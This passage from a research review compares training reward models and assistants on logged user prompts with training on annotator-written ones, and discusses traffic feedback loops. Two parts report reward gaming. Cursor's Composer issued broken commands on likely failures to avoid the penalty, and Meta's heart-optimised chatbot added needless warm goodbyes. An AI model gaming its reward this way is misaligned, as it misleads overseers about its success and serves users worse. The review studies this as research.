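| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 71.5 to 80.0 | 85.7 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 42.1 to 62.8 | 70.1 |
| Arena votes | 62.5 | 59.2 to 64.6 | 70.6 |
| Objective correctness | 65.6 | 60.6 to 64.4 | 75.1 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 59.7 to 70.2 | 73.4 |

WildReward beat all eight reward models it was compared with on objective correctness and on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore length and style. It trailed seven of them on RewardBench, four on Arena votes and three on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. Peng and colleagues think it resists superficial features because users complain about answers that are long but wrong.

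That may be true, but the base model could explain much of the result. Liu and colleagues' model, trained on conventional pairs, did almost as well on the hard part of RM-Bench. Malik and colleagues also found that the base model matters a great deal. With the same training data, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B's base version averaged 64.9 on another benchmark, while one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct averaged 73.3.

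The last column doesn't show that conventional data is better either, since Liu and colleagues used about 140 times as many examples. WildReward does show that a developer can get a competitive reward model from logs alone. It's unclear whether the prompts contributed to that result, because Peng and colleagues changed the sources of the prompts and labels together. In HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA had paid judges compare new answers generated for logged prompts. Applying that method to the same WildChat exchanges would separate the two effects.

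WildReward also differs from the conventional models in its training objective, which uses levels instead of pairs. After a simple adjustment, its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 2.76 percentage points, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM, one of the conventional models. Peng and colleagues attribute the smaller gap partly to this objective, which a developer could also use with ratings of authored prompts.

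### Ten times as many users

Peng and colleagues also trained reward models on equal-sized datasets from different numbers of users. At every size they tried, the model trained on data from ten times as many users did better on the normal part of RM-Bench.

This is one of the better arguments for logs, since few developers could hire as many annotators as a popular product has users. It also agrees with Geva and colleagues' finding that models can learn the habits of a few prolific writers. But having more users makes the prompts more varied as well as the reactions. A dataset from fewer users might also contain more near-copies, because WildChat contains so many copied templates. Both groups of datasets consisted of logged prompts, so the test shows the value of having many users but doesn't compare users with annotators.

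### What 572 labels did to refusals

Users who ask for something dangerous often complain when the assistant refuses. If a developer treats every complaint as evidence of a bad answer, the reward model learns to give refusals low scores.

Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for complaints about justified refusals, and it corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3 percent of the data. They then trained a version of the 4-billion-parameter model without this step:

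| RM-Bench, normal (percent correct) | With corrections | Without corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing is right | 90.4 | 28.5 |
| Answering is right | 72.0 | 97.0 |
| Chat | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| Mathematics | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Code | 65.8 | 64.8 |

When refusal was the right response, the model without the corrections scored well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. It had learned to rate almost any answer above a refusal, which also explains its high score when answering was right. The other scores barely changed, so a developer who tested only chat, mathematics and code would have missed the problem.

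The logged prompts matter here because InstructGPT's data and WildChat both suggest that users send far more sensitive requests than annotators who choose their own tasks. But the error came from the labels, since a paid judge with safety instructions could have marked the same refusals as correct.

Users also react selectively, and the resulting bias is harder to correct. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that some answers are more likely than others to get a reaction, and that silence does not mean dislike. WildReward discards most neutral messages to avoid treating silence as dislike, but its training data then overrepresents the kinds of answers that people respond to.

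### Llama 2's reward models on six test sets

Meta's tests for Llama 2 show how much reward model accuracy can vary with training data even when most of the prompts come from the same source. Meta compared its own two reward models with two public ones, Open Assistant's and SteamSHP-XL, which came from the Stanford Human Preferences team.

| Test set | Who wrote the prompts | SteamSHP-XL | Open Assistant | Meta's safety model | Meta's helpfulness model |
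|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | Annotators | 52.8 | 53.8 | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Meta, safety | Annotators | 43.8 | 53.4 | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | Annotators | 66.8 | 67.7 | 55.4 | 72.0 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | Annotators | 34.2 | 68.4 | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| OpenAI, summaries | Reddit users | 54.7 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 75.5 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | 75.7 | 55.0 | 65.2 | 80.0 |

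Annotators wrote the prompts for four of the test sets. The other two use Reddit posts, which people wrote for their own reasons but addressed to other people rather than a chatbot. Meta trained its helpfulness model partly on public preference data, including data from these collections, so the model's high scores on the Reddit sets don't show that it generalizes from annotators to users.

Comparisons down a column are also unreliable because some test sets contain more close pairs than others, but comparisons along a row are safer. On Anthropic's helpfulness test, Meta's helpfulness model scored 72.0 and its safety model 55.4, although both got at least half of their training comparisons from annotator-written prompts. The main difference was whether annotators had judged the answers for helpfulness or safety. That 16.6-point gap is larger than the gap between the models trained on HelpSteer3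 and on Anthropic's data, so a difference in labeling rules could easily outweigh any effect of prompt source.

SteamSHP-XL scored 34.2 on Anthropic's harmlessness test. Like WildReward without the corrections, it was trained on what people liked and did worse than chance at recognizing the safer answer.

### RewardBench 2: testing on users' prompts

Developers can test reward models on real requests even if they can't agree on which prompts to train on. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mostly from previously unreleased WildChat prompts, so developers could not have trained on them. About 70 percent of the benchmark's prompts (1,313 of 1,865) come from this source. Most of the rest come from CoCoNot, an existing safety collection, and the researchers wrote 102 themselves.

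Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The switch to real users' prompts could explain the drop, but so could the change in format. A reward model chooses between two answers on the original and among four on most of RewardBench 2, which lowers the score from guessing from 50 percent to 25 percent.

To estimate roughly how much the format could matter, suppose a reward model ranks the correct answer above any single wrong one with probability $p$. If its three comparisons were independent, it would rank the correct answer first with probability $p^3$. An earlier Skywork release with 8 billion parameters scores 93.1 percent on RewardBench, and $0.931^3$ is about 0.807, so its score could fall to about 81 percent even if the new comparisons were no harder. It actually scores 71.8 percent on RewardBench 2, so the format might account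 for up to 12 points of the 21-point drop. The true share is probably smaller, because a reward model that underrates the correct answer tends to get all three comparisons wrong together.

RewardBench 2 also added tests of factual accuracy and precise instruction following, and a test called Ties, in which several answers are equally correct. To test instruction following, the researchers appended a constraint to each user's prompt, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. For some of the factual questions, they told models to insert subtle errors in their answers. They also filtered the prompts for quality and cut the set from about 3,000 to 1,865. The benchmark is therefore demanding and built from real requests, but it isn't a representative sample of what users ask.

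Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on the two benchmarks correlated at 0.97. If users' prompts tested abilities that the older prompts missed, some models should have ranked differently on the two benchmarks. The correlation somewhat overstates the agreement, because some of the 17 were deliberately trained on reversed preferences and did badly on both. Scores for other developers' reward models agreed less closely, possibly because those developers had tuned them for the original benchmark.

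Training data still made a large difference on individual tasks. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model separately on two preference mixtures, Tulu and Skywork, each combining several prompt sources. The Tulu version scored 74.3 on factual accuracy and 71.3 on staying on topic, while the Skywork version scored 62.9 and 93.7. Both tests use WildChat prompts, so a reward model can do well on one kind of real request and poorly on another. Researchers could measure how much of the 20-point drop comes from users' prompts by replacing RewardBench 2's WildChat prompts with annotator-written ones while keeping its tasks, answering models and four-answer format.

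## Do assistants trained on logged prompts serve users better?

Several products did better in live tests after their developers trained them on recent user traffic. But no one appears to have published a comparison of how well two chat assistants serve users when one is trained on logged prompts and the other on the same number of annotator-written prompts. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, and some of these take their prompts from the same source as the training data, so a higher score may mean only that the training data resembled the test.

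### The same game with two kinds of training data

The most closely matched comparison comes from LIGHT, the fantasy game whose players used more slang and violence than its paid crowdworkers. Shuster and colleagues trained small dialogue models to reply in character. They measured accuracy by how often a model, shown part of a conversation, picked the real next line from 20 options. Random guessing would be right 5 percent of the time.

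| Training data | Accuracy on players' conversations |
|---|---|
| All of the paid workers' dialogues | 80.63% |
| The same amount of players' data | 83.59% |
| All of the players' data | 85.95% |
| Both sources together | 87.2% |

The players' data was also much cheaper. The researchers bought advertisements to attract players instead of paying them, which cost about a fifth as much per line as hiring workers. Reaching 80.63 percent cost over eight times more with workers' data than with players' data. These figures include only the cost of advertising for players, not the cost of building the game.

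The accuracy test used players' conversations, which favors training on players' data. The researchers also tested on workers' dialogues as they added players' data in two rounds:

| Training data | Workers' dialogues, familiar locations | Workers' dialogues, new locations | Players' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' data only | 87.12% | 82.43% | 81.61% |
| Plus 50,982 examples from players | 87.65% | 82.70% | 84.60% |
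| Plus 230,992 examples from players | 87.72% | 83.48% | 87.63% |

Accuracy rose by 6 points on players' conversations but by about 1 point or less on workers' dialogues, so most of the benefit came from training on data that resembled the test data. The game's developers partly wanted this match, since they were trying to serve players. But better accuracy at predicting what a player would say doesn't show that players enjoy the model's replies more.

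As a more direct measure, the researchers also tracked whether players continued or quit after each short dialogue with a randomly assigned model. Between 68 and 75 percent continued, depending on the model. Adding players' data to the workers' data raised that share by 1.3 percentage points, plus or minus 0.7. This small gain was half the 2.6 points added by a training change that discouraged repetition.

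Larger models did better on the automatic measures but lowered the continuation rate by 3.2 points, so a developer that looked only at accuracy would have chosen a model that players left sooner. In a separate test, crowdworkers found that a larger model contradicted itself and strayed from the topic less often than a smaller one. But they marked 5.3 percent of the larger model's lines as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1 percent for the smaller model.

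LIGHT is limited evidence about chat assistants because its models learned by imitating the players' own lines, so the players supplied both the conversations and the answers. In preference training, models usually write the answers. When the researchers trained on the game models' lines instead of the players', accuracy on players' conversations fell from 86.05 to 73.96 percent. An ordinary chat log has no human-written answers to imitate, so it may offer less of an advantage than LIGHT's data did.

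### Tests that share a source with the training data

InstructGPT's best-known results also come from a test that resembles its training data. On prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training, annotators compared InstructGPT with copies of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the two academic collections, FLAN and T0. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN copy 78 percent of the time and to the T0 copy 79 percent of the time, each plus or minus 4 points. Ouyang and colleagues attribute these results to the academic collections' bias toward tasks that are easy to score and to the difficulty of giving such collections the variety of inputs that real users would send.

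The training methods also differed. InstructGPT was trained with preference comparisons and reinforcement learning, while the FLAN and T0 copies only imitated example answers. OpenAI's supervised model, which also learned only by imitation, from InstructGPT's example answers, beat both copies by nearly as much as InstructGPT did. Most of InstructGPT's lead therefore seems to predate preference training.

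Yet annotators had written most of the supervised model's prompts, so its success doesn't show that customers' own prompts are better than authored ones.

Some evidence suggests that InstructGPT didn't succeed only because its test prompts resembled its training prompts. It still outperformed GPT-3 on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which were generally not phrased as instructions. However, reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered its scores on several academic tests of reading and translation. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text reversed much of this drop, but not all of it. Customers who wanted stories and ideas may not have noticed the difference.

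In a later experiment, reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) varied the share of user data directly. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, each with a different share of its training data from Chatbot Arena and the rest from a private collection covering instructions, languages, mathematics and code. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors.

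| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena and may come from overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of one source.

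Prompts from the Arena have peculiarities that a model could learn. Visitors repeated 7.3 percent of the December 2024 prompts word for word in January 2025. Developers are overrepresented among the site's users, and they may pose more puzzles and mathematics problems than other people do. In one release of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer.

MMLU is a weak test of whether the gains carry over, though, because an assistant can get better at editing letters without learning more chemistry. The MMLU score was also higher with 70 percent Arena data than with 30 percent, so it did not fall steadily as the share rose. Requests from people on another service would have been a better test. If the copy trained on the most Arena data had also won on those, the case that this training serves users better would be much stronger.

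The experiment can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers either, because the Arena examples and the private collection differed in both. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. Still, the results suggest that a developer may not need much traffic to benefit from it. The first 30 percent of Arena data added 19.2 points to the win rate, and the next 40 percent added only 7.2.

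### Users' prompts with another model's answers

A model fine-tuned on a chat log learns to imitate the answers in it, so its performance depends heavily on which model wrote those answers. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on WildChat, where OpenAI's models had written the answers, to make WildLlama. They used the same settings as for Vicuna, a model trained on ShareGPT. On MT-bench, a set of two-part questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, WildLlama scored 6.35 and Vicuna 6.13. WildLlama won 31 percent of their direct comparisons, lost 20 percent and tied the rest. Both models had learned from users' prompts, so these results show only that one log worked somewhat better than the other.

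Llama 2's chat version is a more useful comparison because Meta's annotators wrote the prompts for its preference training. It averaged 6.26 on MT-bench, slightly below WildLlama, which did better on the first part of each question but worse on the follow-up. When GPT-4 judged their answers side by side, the chat version won more often. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because WildLlama had no preference training. Once again, the two models differ in both training method and prompt source.

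Two more versions of Llama 2 7B were trained to imitate conversations from different parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M. One was trained on 45,000 conversations with models from OpenAI and Anthropic and scored 6.03 on MT-bench. The other was trained on 39,000 conversations with open models, chosen by users' votes, and scored 5.86. Visitors to the same website wrote all of the prompts. The second version had less training text, but the open models' weaker answers probably account for part of its lower score.

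*WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) provides stronger evidence about answers. It collected answers to WildChat prompts from many models and found that the choice of model had large and unpredictable effects on benchmark results.

### Where generated prompts did as well

*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training an open model, tests how much WildChat contributed. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on a large mixture of datasets, then repeated the training, leaving out a different source each time. The sources included prompts that a language model had written using personas.

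| Data removed | Average of 12 scores | AlpacaEval 2 (everyday requests) | IFEval (precise instructions) | MATH | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 31.5 | 93.1 |
| WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 31.8 | 95.2 |
| Generated persona prompts | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 30.1 | 93.9 |
| Mathematics data | 58.2 | 12.0 | 70.6 | 23.5 | 93.5 |

Removing WildChat lowered the average by 1.2 points. The drop is probably not due to chance, since five training runs that differed only in their random starting point had averages between 59.8 and 60.1. The largest loss was on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares an assistant's answers with those of a reference model. AlpacaEval takes its prompts from several older collections, not from WildChat, so a shared source can't easily explain the loss. This is some of the better evidence that training on a chat log helps an assistant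 with ordinary requests from other sources.

But the researchers removed both WildChat's prompts and its answers, and replaced neither. They also found that models generally improved with more training data. The test therefore shows that WildChat was useful, but it doesn't show that the same number of good authored prompts would have been less useful.

The generated persona prompts contributed slightly more to the average than WildChat did. Nearly all of their benefit came from IFEval, which checks constraints such as a required number of paragraphs. Some of the personas were meant to produce prompts with precise constraints, so this gain also comes partly from the prompts' resemblance to the test. Removing the persona prompts raised the AlpacaEval score by about a point. A developer's choice between the two sources would therefore depend on which benchmark they trusted.

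The preference stage of *Tulu 3* comes closer to comparing logged and generated prompts. *Tulu 3* added either new WildChat prompts or persona prompts about following instructions to the same base set of comparisons. The resulting assistants averaged 60.86 and 60.84 respectively, a negligible difference. But the two sets differed in more than who wrote the prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers to the WildChat prompts, whereas the researchers created the losing answers to the persona prompts by answering a version of each prompt with one constraint relaxed.

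Other combinations were just as inconclusive. Adding WildChat prompts that the model had already seen during fine-tuning raised one mixture's average score from 61.83 to 62.27, but also adding unseen ones lowered it to 61.55. Generated persona prompts for mathematics and code did not improve the scores they were meant to raise and slightly reduced the average.

The assistants that Xu and colleagues trained on Magpie's generated prompts also outscored one trained on WildChat, though different models had written the answers. These results suggest that generated prompts can match logged ones on benchmarks. The tests didn't measure whether users would be equally happy, because none involved people using the assistants for their own tasks.

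### Training on live traffic

Companies can test assistants on their own users with A/B tests, which randomly assign people to one of two models and compare what they do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people in a live test adapt their next message to the answer they have just read, whereas a benchmark's prompts stay the same whichever model answers them. A live test can therefore reveal a model that answers single questions well but steers conversations in unhelpful directions.

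Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains directly on what its users do. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. No one has to write a request, because the model responds to the code and the programmer's latest action. In September 2025, Cursor released a version trained on which suggestions programmers accepted. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

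$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent.

The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If programmers worked as much as before, they accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. That is better service, but the improvement is smaller than it looks from the 28 percent figure alone.

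Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, takes written requests and is a closer match to a chat assistant. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, but in March 2026 it described a further stage that uses reactions from real users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that developers can simulate a computer much more accurately than they can simulate the person directing it, and that training on live use avoids the mismatch between simulated and real users. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, adjusts the model, checks it on benchmarks and can release the result within about five hours.

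In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. Programmers usually keep an edit because they find it useful, so these measures reflect how well the assistant serves users more directly than a benchmark score does. But the gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. It also doesn't report a comparison with a copy given the same amount of extra training on authored tasks. The tests support adding training on live use to simulation, but they don't show that it is better than more simulation.

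Composer also learned to earn reward without helping users. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to read a file or run a program, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This was harder to recognize as a problem, because asking is often the right response to a vague request. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

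### Recent prompts against older ones

Meta ran a live experiment in which only the prompts for reinforcement learning changed. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained two copies from the same starting model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. They then compared the copies with real users on two measures:

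$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{Y}_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of users in the group and $\bar{Y}_i$ is the fraction of periods in the test week in which user $i$ engaged with the characters. $S_i$ is the user's total engagement, and $A_i$ is 1 if the user engaged at all and 0 otherwise. With recent prompts, depth was 10.6 percent higher and breadth 1.6 percent higher. Depth leaves out people who never engage, so it can rise simply because casual users leave. The rise in breadth makes that explanation less likely.

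Each prompt included the earlier part of the conversation, so the recent prompts contained answers from a more recent model. This may explain the gain better than any change in what users wanted. If so, annotators who write prompts live could provide some of the same benefit, because they also talk to the latest model. The experiment took both sets of prompts from traffic, so it supports keeping logged prompts up to date but doesn't show that they are better than ones written by annotators.

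Meta's model had already improved before the public launch, while the company was relying on conversations with hired testers, researchers and content specialists. Human judges preferred the third version to GPT-4o 37.4 percent of the time and the seventh version 46.2 percent. Small live tests of three early versions also suggested improvement, though some results were within the margin of error.

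After the launch, seven of the eight new versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. Nie and colleagues made other changes at the same time, including letting the characters generate images, so the gains can't all be attributed to logged prompts. Annotators' preferences also remained the main reward. The researchers found users' reactions too noisy for that role, even after extensive filtering.

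The exception was version 12, which the researchers had trained too closely on user traffic. A reward model rated its answers above the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user traffic, but in only 43.7 percent on conversations with internal testers. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 percent. The researchers now treat a large gap between the two scores as a warning, because the user-traffic score alone was misleadingly high.

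### When users' reactions become the target

A live test has the same weakness as a benchmark if it measures what training rewarded. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and trained three versions of the assistant with no weight, moderate weight and high weight on hearts. In live use, the moderate-weight version received 9.7 percent more hearts than the no-weight version, and the high-weight version received 28 percent more.

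Only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so a 28 percent increase means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. Both versions' helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further in the high-weight version. The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and too much weight on hearts could make it repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the assistant can easily get one by saying an unnecessary goodbye.

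Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with people coming back. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. This association doesn't show that training an assistant to collect hearts gives people a better reason to come back, because those who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to send hearts and to return.

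## Does a model's own traffic narrow its later training?

A model's own traffic can in theory narrow its later training through self-reinforcing selection, in which the model's strengths determine who uses it and for what, and that use determines what the developer trains it on next. Researchers have produced this narrowing in simulations, but nobody appears to have observed the whole process in a chat assistant.

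Suppose an assistant writes good English and clumsy Welsh. The developer first invites people it knows, few of whom speak Welsh. Some Welsh speakers try the assistant in Welsh, find the answers poor and leave. Others stay but switch to English. A few keep writing in Welsh, but the developer drops their prompts because none of its annotators can judge the answers. The next version trains on almost no Welsh, although nobody decided to exclude it.

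A group can therefore become underrepresented in the training data at four steps: who gets access, who stays, what those who stay learn not to ask, and what the developer keeps for training. Modest losses compound, so if Welsh requests are 80 percent as likely as English ones to get through each step, they are only 41 percent as likely to get through all four ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). The steps also need different remedies. A developer that counted its Welsh-speaking users would miss the ones who stayed but switched to English.

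### Two groups with different retention

Suppose a product starts with 1,000 users in each of two groups, A and B. In every round, 90 percent of A's users and 70 percent of B's stay. After three rounds, A has 729 users and B has 343, so B's share has fallen from 50 to 32 percent. Without newcomers, it would keep falling toward zero.

Now suppose 100 new users join each group every round. A group's size settles when as many people leave as join, which happens at $100/(1-0.9) = 1{,}000$ users for A and $100/(1-0.7) \approx 333$ for B. Newcomers keep B from disappearing, but the split settles at 75 to 25 instead of returning to even.

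Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give the general form:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\, \nu\big(R_k^{(t)}\big) + b_k, \qquad \alpha_k^{(t)} = \frac{\lambda_k^{(t)}}{\sum_j \lambda_j^{(t)}}$$

Here $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $b_k$ is the number of newcomers, and $\alpha_k^{(t)}$ is the group's share of the users and therefore of the training data. $R_k^{(t)}$ is the model's average loss on that group's requests, and the function $\nu$ maps this loss to the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises.

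The example with 90 and 70 percent is not yet a loop, because retention stays the same whatever the model trains on. To close the loop, let retention depend on a group's share of the training data:

$$\nu_k = 0.8 + g\,(\alpha_k - 0.5)$$

Both groups keep 80 percent of their users when their shares are equal, and $g$ sets how strongly retention responds to a group's share. In this version, group A starts with a small accidental lead, 520 users to 480. Each group still gains 100 users a round, and retention can't rise above 95 percent.

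| Group A's share of users (invented figures) | Weak response ($g = 0.2$) | Strong response ($g = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 52% | 52% |
| After 10 rounds | 51% | 55% |
| After 20 rounds | 50% | 63% |
| After 30 rounds | 50% | 77% |
| Eventually | 50% | 90% |

Each round multiplies the gap between the groups by $0.8 + g/2$ until retention reaches its ceiling. The gap shrinks by 10 percent a round when $g = 0.2$ and grows by 10 percent a round when $g = 0.6$. So whether a product's traffic narrows depends on both whether the loop exists and how much a group's service worsens when its share falls.

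### When one group's gain is another's loss

Hashimoto and colleagues derive the same instability from training itself. In one example, a model must give every user the same number. Half the users want −1 and half want 1, and a user's loss is the squared distance between the number they want and the number the model gives, so training settles on 0. But if a fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group stays and one group is slightly larger, that group pulls the number toward the one it wants, loses fewer users and grows. Near the even split, the imbalance grows by about 10 percent a round.

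They also simulated a classifier that sorted points from two groups of users. One boundary worked well for both groups, but the best boundary for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. Each round, a group gained 1,000 users and kept a fraction of its existing users equal to the classifier's accuracy for that group. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly more data, and retraining then favored it. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds. At 50 percent accuracy that group would settle at 2,000 users, while a group with 99 percent accuracy would grow to 100,000, so the smaller group would nearly vanish from the data even though both gained new users at the same rate.

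A chat assistant has more freedom than either of these models because it can detect that a prompt is in Welsh and answer accordingly. Research on performative prediction, which studies models that influence their later training data, suggests why this matters. In recommender systems, a familiar example, people click on what the system ranks highly, and training on those clicks can push the same items even higher.

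*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose a video's quality is worth 10 minutes and every predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives 10, then 15, then 17.5, and approaches 20. The prediction is inflated, but it still reflects quality. If each predicted minute added more than a minute of viewing, the predictions would grow without limit. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on high predictions prevents this.

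In Hardt's proof, the mix of requests can change in any way, provided that every kind keeps appearing, because the model finds the best prediction for each kind separately. So a falling share of Welsh requests would do no harm as long as some remained. Real assistants probably fall between this case and Hashimoto and colleagues' single boundary. They can treat Welsh and English differently, but they learn both from limited data with the same parameters.

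The number of prompts may also matter more than the share. If a product's traffic grows tenfold while the Welsh share halves, the developer has five times as many Welsh prompts as before. In the example with $g$, the smaller share would count as a loss for Welsh speakers, but the assistant might well serve them better.

### Who gets access

For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted API customers from a waitlist. Ouyang and colleagues report that the list began with OpenAI employees and that this biased the eventual group of customers toward the company's networks. They don't measure the bias, which may have weakened as more people heard about the API. The waitlist also influenced the prompts that OpenAI's annotators wrote, some of which they based on waitlist applications.

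A customer and the people it serves also have different access to the model. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform longer, which those people may not want. A log of the customer's prompts represents the people who build the product better than the people who use it.

### Who stays

Hashimoto and colleagues also ran a user retention experiment with people. They trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, varying the share written in African-American English from 10 to 90 percent. Participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used one of the systems to retype ten tweets written in either African-American or Standard American English, then said whether they would keep using the system. The experiment collected 1,000 responses.

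The researchers used these answers to estimate retention for each mix of training data, then simulated the later rounds because retraining the systems on the people who stayed would have been too expensive. The participants also typed assigned tweets, so they didn't necessarily speak the dialect, and they could say "I would keep using this" without having to follow through. Each system predicted a word only from the one before it, so it was far less able than a chat assistant to recognize a dialect and adapt.

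Participants' comments suggested that they cared more about whether the system could complete slang than whether it could complete common words, so the training loss was an imperfect measure of satisfaction. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) allows for such differences by letting retention depend on whatever matters to users in a given setting, which might be accuracy in speaker verification or approval in lending. One group might leave a chat assistant because of errors and another because of refusals.

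Evidence from chat products is mostly correlational. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the most active Bing Copilot users completed more of their tasks than the least active, by 19.3 percentage points for summaries and 4.6 for writing. This fits the idea that people stay when an assistant works for them. But the most active users already differed from the others in their earliest conversations, and the model used to rate task completion may have partly measured how concrete the requests were.

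People who vary their wording early tend to use a chatbot for longer. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* measures how much the wording varied across a person's first few WildChat requests, on a scale where 0 means identical. An increase of 0.01 was associated with about 5 to 6 percent more days of later use. Trying different wordings may help people get good answers, or keen users may try more things. Either way, a log contains more from these people than from those who tried one wording and stopped using the chatbot.

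None of these results compares how a new model version affects retention in different groups. The randomized test in the game LIGHT doesn't either, because it measured only the average effect on whether players continued.

### What users learn not to ask

Customers' prompts to GPT-3 and InstructGPT suggest that people fit their requests to the model. GPT-3 continued text, so a customer who wanted a simpler version of a passage might write, "My second grader asked me what this passage means", paste in the passage, and add, "I rephrased it for him in plain terms that a second grader could understand:". With InstructGPT, the customer could write, "Summarize this for a second-grade student:". OpenAI's researchers made up these examples to resemble real traffic.

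A developer looking only at GPT-3's log might have concluded that hardly anyone wanted to give a model instructions, and might then have trained the next model on few of them. OpenAI avoided this by having annotators write instructions for the first InstructGPT model.

The contrast isn't a controlled experiment, because the two models may have had different customers. The old continuation style also persisted. Annotators labeled 15.5 percent of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward model training set that way, although about a fifth of that set came from OpenAI's own annotators.

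*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people made at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture with an image generator, without being told which model they had. Among the 1,893 participants in the final sample, those with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24 percent longer than those with the older DALL-E 2, and the difference grew over successive attempts.

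The researchers then ran the same prompts on both models. Giving DALL-E 2 users' prompts to DALL-E 3 produced about half of the improvement between the two groups. The other half came from the prompts people had written for DALL-E 3. Those prompts gave no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2, so its users had little reason to write them.

A log from a weaker model may therefore lack detail that people would give a better one. The experiment lasted one session, offered a bonus for the best results, and covered only images. It shows that people change how they phrase a request, but not that they stop making it.

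The evidence that people stop asking is weaker. Wang and colleagues suggested that early ChatGPT users kept their non-English requests simple, but only to explain why annotators saw smaller differences between answers in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference. They acknowledge that the annotators for that part, who came from a different company, may simply have given more cautious ratings.

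### Do users keep adapting?

Two studies from May 2026 followed individual users over time. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* covers 139,535 WildChat conversations by 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024. It separates each opening request into its content (such as "a template email for school") and the wording around it (such as "I need"). Among 2,032 long-term users, new kinds of content kept appearing at a steady rate, while the wording soon settled. The fitted curves give about 14 kinds of content after 20 conversations, but only three or four kinds of wording. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's conversations, the gradual settling disappeared.

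People also tended to keep using their early wording. Those who wrote "please" in at least one of their first five conversations used it in 29 percent of later ones, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else. This could be a habit they formed with the chatbot or just how they write, and the study makes no causal claim.

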